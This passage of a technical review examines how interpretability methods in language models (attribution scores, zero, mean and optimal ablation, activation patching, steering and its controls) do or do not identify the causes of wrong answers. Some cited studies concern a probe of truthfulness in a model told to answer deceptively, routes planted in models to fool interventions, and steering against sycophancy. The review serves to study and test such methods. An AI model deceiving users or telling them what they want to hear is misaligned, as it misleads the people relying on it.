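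The replacement value matters because attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the old value and the new one. Suppose connection P carries a current of 10 in the clip under test and averages 9.5 in other clips, while connection Q carries 2 and averages 0. If each unit of current adds 1 to the output, deleting P lowers the output by 10 and deleting Q lowers it by 2. Replacing each current with its average lowers the output by 0.5 for P and 2 for Q. The ranking reverses because nearly all of P's current is there whatever the fly is looking at.

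The deletion score predicted the effects of actual deletions well, with a correlation of about 0.89. Integrated gradients did worse than the simpler score, at about 0.48, even when Dhawan matched the replacement value. A likely reason is that his path scaled all 604 connections at once, while the interventions changed one connection at a time. The lesson for language models is that a score computed against zero shouldn't be used to predict the effect of patching in a donor's activation, or vice versa.

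A mismatch of this kind may also partly explain the worst result in this literature. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined two open reward models with 8 billion parameters each. A reward model rates the quality of a response with a single number, the reward, which developers use to train chat models. The reward is a dot product between the final residual stream and a fixed direction, so direct logit attribution (DLA) can be applied to it instead of the margin.

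Nadaf scored 64 components in each of two models, Skywork and ArmoRM, covering the attention and MLP parts of 32 layers. For the intervention, he ran each model on the better of two responses and patched in one component's activations from the worse one. The Spearman correlation between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the patch effects averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Patching took about half an hour per pair of responses, and each average covers only three pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The individual correlations range from −0.45 to +0.13. These results show that attribution scores can fail to predict which components have the largest patch effects, but not that the two rankings usually run in opposite directions.

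DLA scores and patch effects differ most clearly on the helpfulness pair for Skywork. The last three MLPs had the highest DLA scores, with 5.6 for the final one. Patching had the largest effects at the first two MLPs (30.3 and 11.5) and the first attention layer (6.1), but almost no effect at the late MLPs.

We should expect large effects in the early layers. DLA counts only what a component writes directly at the last position, whereas the patch replaced the component's output at every position, which also changed the output of all the later layers. Patching the first MLP across a whole response is close to swapping the text. Still, an effect of 30.3 is suspiciously large, since the better and worse responses in the helpfulness set differ by only 6.4 on average. The patch probably produced a mixture of two responses unlike anything the model normally processes.

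The small effects of the three late MLPs are harder to explain. Nadaf attributes them to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the missing contribution. That could explain the first two, but only the final rescaling comes after the last MLP, so no later component could have compensated for it. The last MLP may instead make a large total contribution that is nearly the same for both responses, so that swapping one for the other changes almost nothing, as with connection P.

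### Scores that explain a probe

Some studies compute attribution scores for the output of a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, rather than for the model's own output. These scores indicate which features affect the probe's output. A separate experiment then tests whether those features also affect the model's output.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution scores with intervention effects for movie-review sentences in GPT-2 small. They trained a linear probe and a small neural-network probe on SAE features from layer 7 to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They scored the features with integrated gradients, gradient times activation and SHAP, a method for computing or approximating Shapley values. To measure causal effects, they steered 116 features one by one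 and recorded the difference between GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

For the neural-network probe, the three scores correlated fairly well with one another (0.42 to 0.80) but much less with the effects of the interventions. The correlation with the *size* of the effect was 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient times activation. The correlations with the *direction* of the effect were all slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Agreement among scores is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right about the model. All three describe the same probe, so they would agree even if GPT-2 never used the information the probe relies on.

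The scores also failed to predict direction for another reason, which is easiest to see with the linear probe. There, a feature's SHAP score is its weight in the probe times the difference between its activation and a baseline. The baseline was the average over 100 sentences, and the scores were averaged over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset. The average difference between two samples of the same dataset should be close to zero, so the sign of the averaged score depends mostly on chance. The probe's raw weights don't have this problem, and they correlated with the direction of the steering effects at 0.41. Scores for single sentences avoid it too. Among active features, their correlation with the direction of ablation effects was weak but positive, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

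Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP scores on sentences they had changed in a known way. When they appended a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the features whose activations had changed, with an AUROC of 0.79. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen changed feature scores above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the AUROC fell to 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible explanation is that the scores are low for features that are no longer active. Either would be a problem for errors caused by something missing, such as a fact the model failed to recall.

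*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies a probe for whether a factual statement is true. The probe's direction in the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. When the model was told to answer deceptively, removing the whole direction flipped 18% of its "True" or "False" answers. To find which SAE features account for this effect, Tiwari and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by how closely their decoder directions align with the probe, and again by the average size of the gradient of the True–False logit difference. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists.

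They ablated several sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped:

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's output, including activation | 17.6% |
| High rank for both probe alignment and gradient | 12.1% |
| Probe alignment only | 6.1% |
| Gradient only | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

Ablating the probe-aligned set flipped half as many answers as ablating the set that ranked high on both lists, even though it removed more of the residual stream (13.9% of its length, against 5.7%), so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. The random set is a weaker comparison than it looks, because most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.

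The gradient ranking's poor performance need not contradict the results of Guo and colleagues, because the score here was the gradient alone, without the activation, so a feature could rank near the top while being switched off. Tiwari and colleagues also averaged absolute values, which discards the sign, so a set of high-ranking features may contain some that push towards "True" and others that push towards "False". They saw such opposing effects cancel when they enlarged the shared set, as the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126.

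Most of the flips did not correct errors, either. In a run with 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Ablating the features does affect the answer, but it pushes the model towards "False" whether or not the statement is false.

### Outcomes with a slope of zero

For some outcomes, a linear score fails by construction. Researchers sometimes want to know how much an edit disturbs the model's whole output, and measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token distribution $p$ and the edited one $q$:

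$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The KL divergence between the unedited and edited models' output distributions is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. It is therefore at its minimum at the unedited model, where its gradient is zero. For small edits, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. With two equally likely tokens, for example, moving 0.1 of probability from one to the other gives a divergence of 0.020, and moving 0.2 gives 0.087, roughly four times as much. A gradient taken at the unedited model doesn't capture this growth because it measures only linear change.

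Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, points out that attribution patching estimates this quantity as zero for every component, whatever the true effect. He therefore ablated the features instead, 100 for each model and task. A researcher unaware of this problem could easily take the zeros as evidence that no component matters.

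The problem is the starting point, and KL divergence can work as an outcome if its slope there isn't zero. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026), models judged ethical dilemmas with or without a suggestion in the prompt that the author was in the wrong. The researchers trained a small network to edit the residual stream at each token so that the model would behave as though someone had added or removed the suggestion. Their outcome was the KL divergence from this target behaviour. The unedited model behaved differently from the target, so the slope wasn't zero. They also used integrated gradients, with a path from no edits to all of them.

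They then removed single edits, ten per response, and compared the measured effects with the scores. The median correlation was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Ranking the edits by edit norm alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so a good part of the agreement may be due to larger edits having larger effects. The choice of edits probably also raised the correlations, because five of the ten were the highest-scoring edits in the response and five were random, and edits with widely varying scores are easier to rank than similar ones.

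### Using a score as a shortlist

Researchers usually need a short list of candidates to test, not a prediction of every effect, and scores are better at producing that list than the correlations suggest. In the fly model, the mismatched deletion score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the measured effects, but its AUROC for the 20 most important connections was 0.93. Correcting the replacement value raised the AUROC to 0.97. Still, the 20 highest-scoring connections included only about 10 of the true top 20 with the mismatched score and 13 with the matched one, so a researcher who wants to catch most of them would do better to test well beyond the first 20.

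Identifying the single most effective feature is harder. Guo and colleagues checked how often each method gave the top rank to the feature with the largest steering effect at one maximum activation. The gradient score did so in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3 for the importance test and 1 for the fitted slope. The gradient score did much better than the other two methods, but it still missed the most effective feature in 12 combinations.

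Knowing the effect of each connection on its own is also not enough to identify a mechanism. Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections in the fly model, deleted the rest, and checked whether the network still responded correctly to at least six of eight clips. Even when he ranked the connections by their *measured* effects, he typically had to keep 320 of the 604 to reach that threshold.

Gradient scores are a reasonable way to shortlist components that may explain a wrong answer when they measure effects on the model's own margin, assume the same replacement value and token positions as the planned intervention, and are used for an edit no larger than naturally occurring activations. Even then, saturation can cause them to miss important features, because two features that are each sufficient for the error may both score zero. Testing only the highest-scoring components can't reveal these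 omissions, so it makes sense to also test some low-scoring components chosen at random, and to ablate some of those in pairs.

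## Which kind of intervention supports which causal claim?

Every intervention compares the model's actual run with a run that didn't happen, so its result depends on which alternative the researcher chose. In the toy error, the margin was −2, A had an activation of 4, and each unit of A lowered the margin by 0.5. Suppose A averages 3 on questions about capitals, and is 1 on a similar question that the model answers correctly. If no later component responds, setting A to zero gives a margin of 0, the average gives −1.5, and the value from the correct run gives −0.5. All three results are right, but they answer different questions:

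| Intervention | Question it answers | What a change of answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | What if the component had written nothing? | The error depends on the component's output, or zero disrupted the model |
| Mean ablation | What if it had written its average output? | The error depends on how this prompt's value differs from the average |
| Resample ablation | What if it had the value from a random prompt? | The error depends on this prompt's value, or the other value disrupted the model |
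| Optimal ablation | What if it had written the least disruptive constant? | The error depends on information about this prompt |
| Patching the correct run into the failing run | Would the error survive the correct run's value? | The failing value was necessary for the error |
| Patching the failing run into the correct run | Would the failing value cause the error here? | The failing value is sufficient in this run |
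| Removing a direction | What if the stream had nothing along this direction? | The error depends on something along it |
| Steering | Can a push along this direction change the answer? | The direction can control the answer |

### What to put in place of the missing value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) describes two ways a replacement value can disrupt the model, called deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt from later layers, while spoofing gives them false information. Under spoofing, they may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. If the wrong answer "Sydney" disappears because of spoofing, we have learned little about what the component contributed to the error.

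Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove everything a component carries about the prompt, but they differ in how much misleading information they put in its place. Zero ablation inserts a value that an attention head almost never outputs exactly, though it suits SAE features better because most of them are inactive on most tokens. Mean ablation usually inserts a more typical value, but the mean can fall between two common values and match no real prompt. Resample ablation inserts a value the component actually produced, but on a different, randomly chosen prompt.

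Optimal ablation uses the constant that changes the model's outputs least over a set of prompts:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. Li and Janson use gradient descent, starting from the mean, to find $a^*$, the constant that minimizes the average $L$. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and none of them does less damage than $a^*$. They therefore attribute any extra damage from another replacement that ignores the prompt to spoofing.

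The test used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct answer is "John". For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So on this task, most of the damage from the three usual methods came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation also ranked components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

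When explaining errors, the choice of prompts matters as much as the ablation formula. If A is close to 4 on every question the model gets wrong, its average over those questions is also about 4, so mean ablation changes almost nothing even if A causes all the errors. Optimal ablation has the same weakness because it can choose a constant that preserves the wrong answers. It helps to include questions the model answers correctly.

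In a small single-author report on an online forum, the choice of ablation changed whether an attention head appeared to drive a feature. The author trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that is active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find which head drives it, the author ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences containing a repeated token. Setting head 3's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing that output with its average raised the activation by 7%. Mean ablation of the other heads didn't reveal a clear source either.

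The author concludes that zero ablation produced a spurious result by putting the model in a state it never encounters. That may be right, but the averages came from the same kind of sequences, so mean ablation preserved anything head 3 writes throughout them. The head could still supply a constant input that the feature depends on. The comparison does undermine the claim that head 3 signals to the feature when a word is repeated. The effect sizes come from one run on one layer, and the author didn't try resample ablation.

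### Patching in both directions

A patch from a well-matched prompt is more specific than an ablation because it changes only what differs between the two runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. *Denoising* copies an activation from the correct run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the correct behaviour. *Noising* copies an activation from the corrupted run into the correct run to test whether the original activation is necessary for that behaviour.

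When the behaviour we want to explain is the error, the roles swap: copying the correct run's value into the failing run now tests necessity, and the reverse copy tests sufficiency. One direction alone can miss a cause:

| How two features cause the error | Copy one failing value into the correct run | Copy one correct value into the failing run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | The error appears | The error remains |
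| Both are needed | No error | The error disappears |

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) likewise argues that, for correct behaviour, sufficiency tests are more informative when components can act alone, and necessity tests are more informative when components have to act together.

Sufficiency tests also tend to favour late components. In a worked example from *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a neuron combines information about the words "Nobel" and "Peace" after an earlier head has helped bring them together. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the word embeddings as necessary, but denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient, because by that stage the model has already combined the inputs. At the extreme, copying the entire final state of the residual stream always reproduces the donor's answer, so the result does not show how the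 donor run produced it.

Many errors have no closely matched prompt that the model answers correctly. Nadaf's software library offers zero ablation for these cases, but he warns that it always takes the model outside its normal range.

### Removing a direction, and steering

Several interventions change the residual stream only along one direction $v$, which we take to have length 1. The dot product $v^\top r$ measures how far the stream $r$ extends along $v$, and the edit moves this to a target $\tau$:

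$$r' = r + (\tau - v^\top r)\,v$$

Setting $\tau = 0$ removes the direction $v$, and setting $\tau$ to the value from a donor run patches along $v$. Steering instead adds the same multiple of $v$ regardless of what the stream already contains.

Removing a direction removes everything written along it, including contributions from features other than the one being studied. Suppose $v$ is feature A's decoder direction and A's activation is 4, so ablating A subtracts $4v$. If another feature has activation 5 and its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.4 with $v$, it adds another 2 along $v$. Removing the direction then subtracts $6v$, and we can't attribute the whole effect to A. Later layers may write along $v$ again, so a null result at one layer doesn't show that the direction is irrelevant.

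If steering changes a model's answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the steering direction can control the answer from that layer. But steering may prevent the error without acting on its cause. Steering experiments also need a control for edit norm, the length of the vector that an edit adds to the residual stream.

### The reconstruction baseline

SAE experiments add a complication, because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce its input exactly. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that it fails to reconstruct. If a researcher changes feature $j$ from $a_j$ to $\tau$, decodes the result and puts it back into the model, the activation changes by

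$$(\tau - a_j)\,d_j - e$$

The first term is the intended edit. The second removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, even if the researcher changes no features.

Suppose the margin is −2, and passing the activation through the SAE without an edit raises it to −0.5. Also ablating a feature raises it to +0.3. The answer is now correct, but only 0.8 of the 2.3 increase in the margin is due to the feature.

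Xie and Al-Moubayed account for SAE reconstruction error by comparing each edited run with a run that passes through the SAE unedited, the *reconstruction baseline*. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026), which studies image models, instead keeps the original activation and adds only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions. The reconstruction errors cancel, leaving $(\tau - a_j)\,d_j$, the same edit that Nourbakhsh and colleagues use for language models.

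The difference vector is usually better for explaining an error, because the baseline measures the feature's effect in a run that the SAE has already altered. If the SAE has moved the margin from −2 to −0.5, the answer is much easier to flip. If the unedited pass already gives the correct answer, there is no error left to repair. Neither method tests $e$, so neither can detect a cause that the SAE missed.

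### The expected answer by an unused route

An intervention can produce exactly the expected answer without using the model's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The signal passes through the third unit. The first unit is *disconnected* because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is *dormant* because it is always zero, although changing it would affect the output.

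For an input of 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and for a donor run with input 5, it is (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the donor run gives an output of 5, as expected. We can instead patch along the direction midway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ along $v$ only because of the first unit, but moving along $v$ changes both units equally. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used a difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second unit, which never varies in normal runs. Judged by the output alone, this patch looks as successful as the first.

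Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the recipient. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the model's behaviour as intended. Here, the patch was supposed to make the model respond as if the two names had swapped places. They searched both the MLP neurons and the residual stream in layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to the 768-dimensional residual stream, so activity in at least 2,304 dimensions has no effect on its output.

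| What they patched in layer 8 | Share of the preference for the correct name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect vanished when they left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. They conclude that the patch activated a pathway that GPT-2 doesn't normally use. They present the residual-stream direction, which they also checked against the known mechanism, as an example of a successful search.

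### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the third unit is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the unit that carries the signal appears to be an illusion.

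This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length 1, and if we rescale the remainder to that length, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but rescaling removes the objection. This still doesn't show that the test works, because the supposedly illusory direction leaves the same remainder and also passes. With only one output, the test can't distinguish the two routes. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in this network artificial, since a change of coordinates makes the illusory direction play the role of the good one.

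The reply's more general argument is stronger. Activations in a network can vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, so a faithful representation may include some of this variation. Finding it doesn't prove that a patch is misleading.

Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 evidence. They regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the model's preference for it without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters because three such components together could change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably criticise this as overfitting.

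The two groups agree on much of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task, the best direction flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups still disagree mostly about whether an unused route is an illusion or a discovery about the network. For someone explaining an error, it matters more whether the route was active in the failing run, which a successful patch doesn't establish.

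### Planting an unused route on purpose

In a real model, nobody knows which interventions succeed by a route the model doesn't normally use. In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such routes into four open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They added units to a later MLP. These units become active only when the MLP's input goes further in some direction than it did on any benchmark prompt, and the models answered those prompts as before.

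The tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off and counted the result as a wrong-mechanism success if the answer flipped back. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in total.

Checking whether the edited activation is close to activations from normal runs was a poor safeguard against wrong-mechanism successes. The distance to the nearest normal activation identified them with an AUROC of at most 0.62 across both tasks, and only 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task. Values below 0.5 mean that these successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones were.

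Liu and Chen suggest that the planted routes let a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. Their design probably contributed to this, because they gave the planted units strong effects. Natural routes might not produce scores so far below chance. But distance has a weakness under any design, because it doesn't measure how sensitive later layers are to a change. A large change may therefore be harmless, and a small one may matter a lot.

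Their alternative, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*, tests what happens after the edit. They record the range of each later MLP neuron in normal runs that give the same answer as the edited run. Then they repeat the intervention while *clamping* the neurons, which means forcing each one to stay within its range. If $g$ is the logit difference between the two answers after the intervention, the score is

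$$H = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(g)\,(g - g_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{typical size of } g \text{ in normal runs}}$$

For example, suppose an edit gives a difference of +1.5, clamping lowers it to −0.5, and the typical size is 2.5. The drop is 2, so the score is 2/2.5 = 0.8, and the answer flips back. The edit depended on neuron activity that normal runs with that answer don't contain.

Clamping identified wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. This is partly a sanity check, since clamping nearly undoes what Liu and Chen planted. In a harder test, they spread the route over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so that only the combination was unusual. The AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A second version first replaces each layer's activity with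 an approximation based on 30 similar normal runs. It reached 0.73 to 0.85 on most of the larger models' tasks, but was at chance (0.48) for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

Searching for the most effective direction makes the problem worse. On the pronoun task, when the planted routes were of easily detectable kinds, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen reduced this share from nearly all to under 5% by penalising unusual activity in later layers during the search. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so the model's own mechanism was available all along, and DAS had found an easier route.

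In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, which had to avoid the direction found by ordinary DAS and the main directions in which activations vary. When it had to avoid only a few of those main directions, about 30% of its successes on the verb task looked suspicious by this measure. These results are only partly reassuring about ordinary patches. In the models with planted routes, the same check caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved unusual combinations. The clamping also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss routes through attention.

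Liu and Chen accept that an unused route may not matter if the claim is only that a direction can control the answer. It does matter for explaining errors. They kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their successful interventions turned correct answers into wrong ones and did not test repairs. To test a repair in the same way, a researcher would need runs in which the model answers correctly without intervention. For a question that the model always gets wrong, those runs would have to come from other questions.

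## How should the size of an intervention be controlled?

In the toy error, setting feature A to zero moves the residual stream by 4 and raises the margin by 2. Setting feature B to zero moves the stream by 10 and raises the margin by 1. As before, this assumes that no later component responds and that the final rescaling stays fixed. A's total effect is twice B's, and its effect per unit of movement is five times B's. The two measures can rank the features differently. If B's activation were 30, zeroing it would raise the margin by 3, more than zeroing A does, but its effect per unit of movement would still be a fifth of A's.

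The effect is how much the feature contributed on this prompt, while the effect per unit depends only on the feature's direction. Both measures are useful, but neither rules out that an edit of the same size in almost any direction would have changed the answer. To test this, researchers compare the edit with a control edit of the same size, so they first have to define "the same size".

### Measuring an edit

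The basic measure is the edit norm, the length of the added vector $\Delta$. For one SAE feature moved from activation $a_j$ to $\tau$, it is

$$\|\Delta\| = |\tau - a_j|\,\|d_j\|$$

If every decoder direction has length 1, as in the toy error, the norm of the edit equals the size of the change in activation. Otherwise, edits to two features with equal activations can differ in size.

When an edit changes several features at one token, the changes add as vectors, and the size of the edit is the length of their sum. Changes of length 4 and 10 combine to a length of about 10.8 if they are at right angles, 14 if they point in the same direction and 6 if they point in opposite directions. A control for a set of features therefore has to match the length of the combined change rather than the total of the individual lengths.

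For an edit that covers several tokens, the total norm is

$$\|\Delta\|_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sum_t \|\Delta_t\|^2}$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the change at token $t$. Steering by a vector of length 4 at 25 tokens gives a total of 20. So does a single edit of length 20 at one token, which may disrupt the model in a very different way. It makes sense to report the norm per token as well as the total.

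Raw lengths are also hard to compare across layers and models. An edit of length 10 is large if the stream itself has length 20 and tiny if it has length 1,000. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the edit norm by the average length of the unedited stream at the same layer:

$$\eta = \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|r\|}$$

The choice of units can change a study's conclusion. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. The same raw coefficient moved the residual stream by 12% to 27% of its length, with no clear relation to model size. In raw units, with a fixed layer and a simple measure of success, larger models seemed easier to steer. The trend was no longer significant once they set the strength as a fraction of the stream's length and used separate concepts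 to choose the layer and strength. Correcting the units alone removed the trend, but so did correcting only the measure of success or only the choice of layer and strength. A moderate trend could still exist, because the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.11 to +0.73 per doubling of model size.

### Random directions are easy to beat

The most common control keeps the length of the edit and replaces its direction with a random one. How hard is that to beat?

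Take a residual stream with $d$ dimensions and a random direction $v$ of length 1. The squares of $v$'s entries add up to 1, and no dimension is special, so each square averages $1/d$. We can choose the axes so that one of them is the answer-difference direction $u$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top u)^2\big] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{typical size of } v^\top u \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

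With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the typical dot product is 1/64, so a random edit of norm 10 shifts the toy margin by about 0.16, up or down. Zeroing B shifts it by 1, more than six times as much, even though B's direction is only about six degrees from perpendicular to $u$. Almost any feature slightly connected to the answer would therefore pass this test.

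*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a steering direction with 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B, whose stream has 5,120 dimensions. The dot products had a standard deviation of 0.0141, close to the formula's 0.0140.

For small edits at earlier layers, the gradient of the margin, scaled by its length, replaces $u$. Larger random edits require running the model.

The random control is still worth running because some errors have margins close to zero. If the margin in the toy model is −0.1 instead of −2, about a quarter of random edits of norm 10 would repair the error. A method that repaired 30% of such errors with edits of that size would do only slightly better than random edits.

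### Directions the model actually uses

Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A random direction chosen without accounting for this lies mostly where activations barely vary. A stronger control is a direction sampled using the activations' covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary along each direction and which entries vary together.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and compared the results with random replacements at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions much more. This looked pathological, because the SAE errors seemed to lie in the directions that most affected the model's predictions.

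Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with a better control. They drew two random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between them as the direction of the edit. In Heimersheim's earlier version, the edit moved the current activation towards a random one. This partly deletes the current activation, which disrupts the model more than other edits of equal length.

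With the new control, the reconstruction errors no longer looked pathological. Across about two million tokens, their average effect on the output was generally close to the control's, and nearly the same at layer 6. The gap varied considerably between layers, so the control didn't fully resolve the puzzle. The result also doesn't show that SAE errors are harmless, because the control edits disrupt the model too.

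The better control also changed the result for SAE features. Lee and Heimersheim moved the residual stream at layer 6 along the directions of SAE features that were inactive in the text. For every SAE they tested, this changed the output more than moving along random directions did. Compared with the covariance-matched directions, features had larger effects for some SAEs and smaller effects for others.

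Covariance matching has a drawback for explaining errors. The control directions it produces are mixtures of whatever the model represents, so some of them may also affect the answer. A candidate feature whose effect only equals that of these controls isn't special, but it may still have contributed to the error.

### Matching the disruption

Two edits of equal length can disturb the model's output by very different amounts. Some researchers therefore match edits on their side effects instead, measured as the KL divergence between the original and edited outputs on unrelated prompts. Luo and colleagues give the approximation for a small edit of strength $c$ along a direction $v$:

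$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average divergence and $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a push in each direction.

For example, suppose a push of length 1 along P causes a divergence of 0.01 on unrelated prompts, and a push of the same length along Q causes 0.0001. Because the divergence grows with the square of the length, Q needs a push of length 10 to cause as much disruption as P. We then compare P at length 1 with Q at length 10 to see which direction moves the margin more for the same disruption. Matching on edit norm would instead compare the two directions at the same length.

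Neither kind of matching suits every purpose. Matching on disruption more directly checks whether an edit repaired an error by disrupting the model in general. But the result depends on which unrelated prompts the researcher picks and how many output tokens she measures.

### Shuffled labels

Steering directions usually come from pairs of examples. For each pair, a researcher subtracts the activation for the unwanted behaviour from the activation for the wanted one, then averages the differences over all pairs. A *label-shuffled* control randomly flips the signs of these differences before averaging, which makes the labels meaningless while keeping the examples, layer and procedure the same. For errors, each pair could be a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. If shuffled directions repaired as many errors as the real one, the distinction between correct and wrong answers wouldn't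 explain the repairs.

Luo and colleagues tested this control on a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Qwen3-14B. They built the direction from 128 pairs, drew 320 directions from each of three control families, and adjusted every direction's strength to cause about the same disruption on neutral prompts. The sycophancy direction shifted the logit difference between the two answers by 4.23 on average.

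| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the real direction | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 |
| Label-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 |

The real direction passed the first two comparisons of average effect but narrowly failed the third, at a strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. The random directions also did surprisingly well, probably because many cause little disruption per unit of length and so received larger doses.

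The cosines in the last column explain much of the third result. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. The four that beat the real direction all had cosines above 0.8, so they were in effect slightly different versions of it.

The arithmetic of shuffling makes this likely. Suppose each pair's difference consists of 3 units along the real direction and 4 units in a direction that varies from pair to pair. With correct labels, the 3s add up and the 4s mostly cancel. With random signs, both parts mostly cancel. What remains keeps roughly the original proportion of 3 to 4, so its typical cosine with the real direction is around 3/5. Rescaling the shuffled direction to full strength then restores much of what the shuffling removed. The general estimate is

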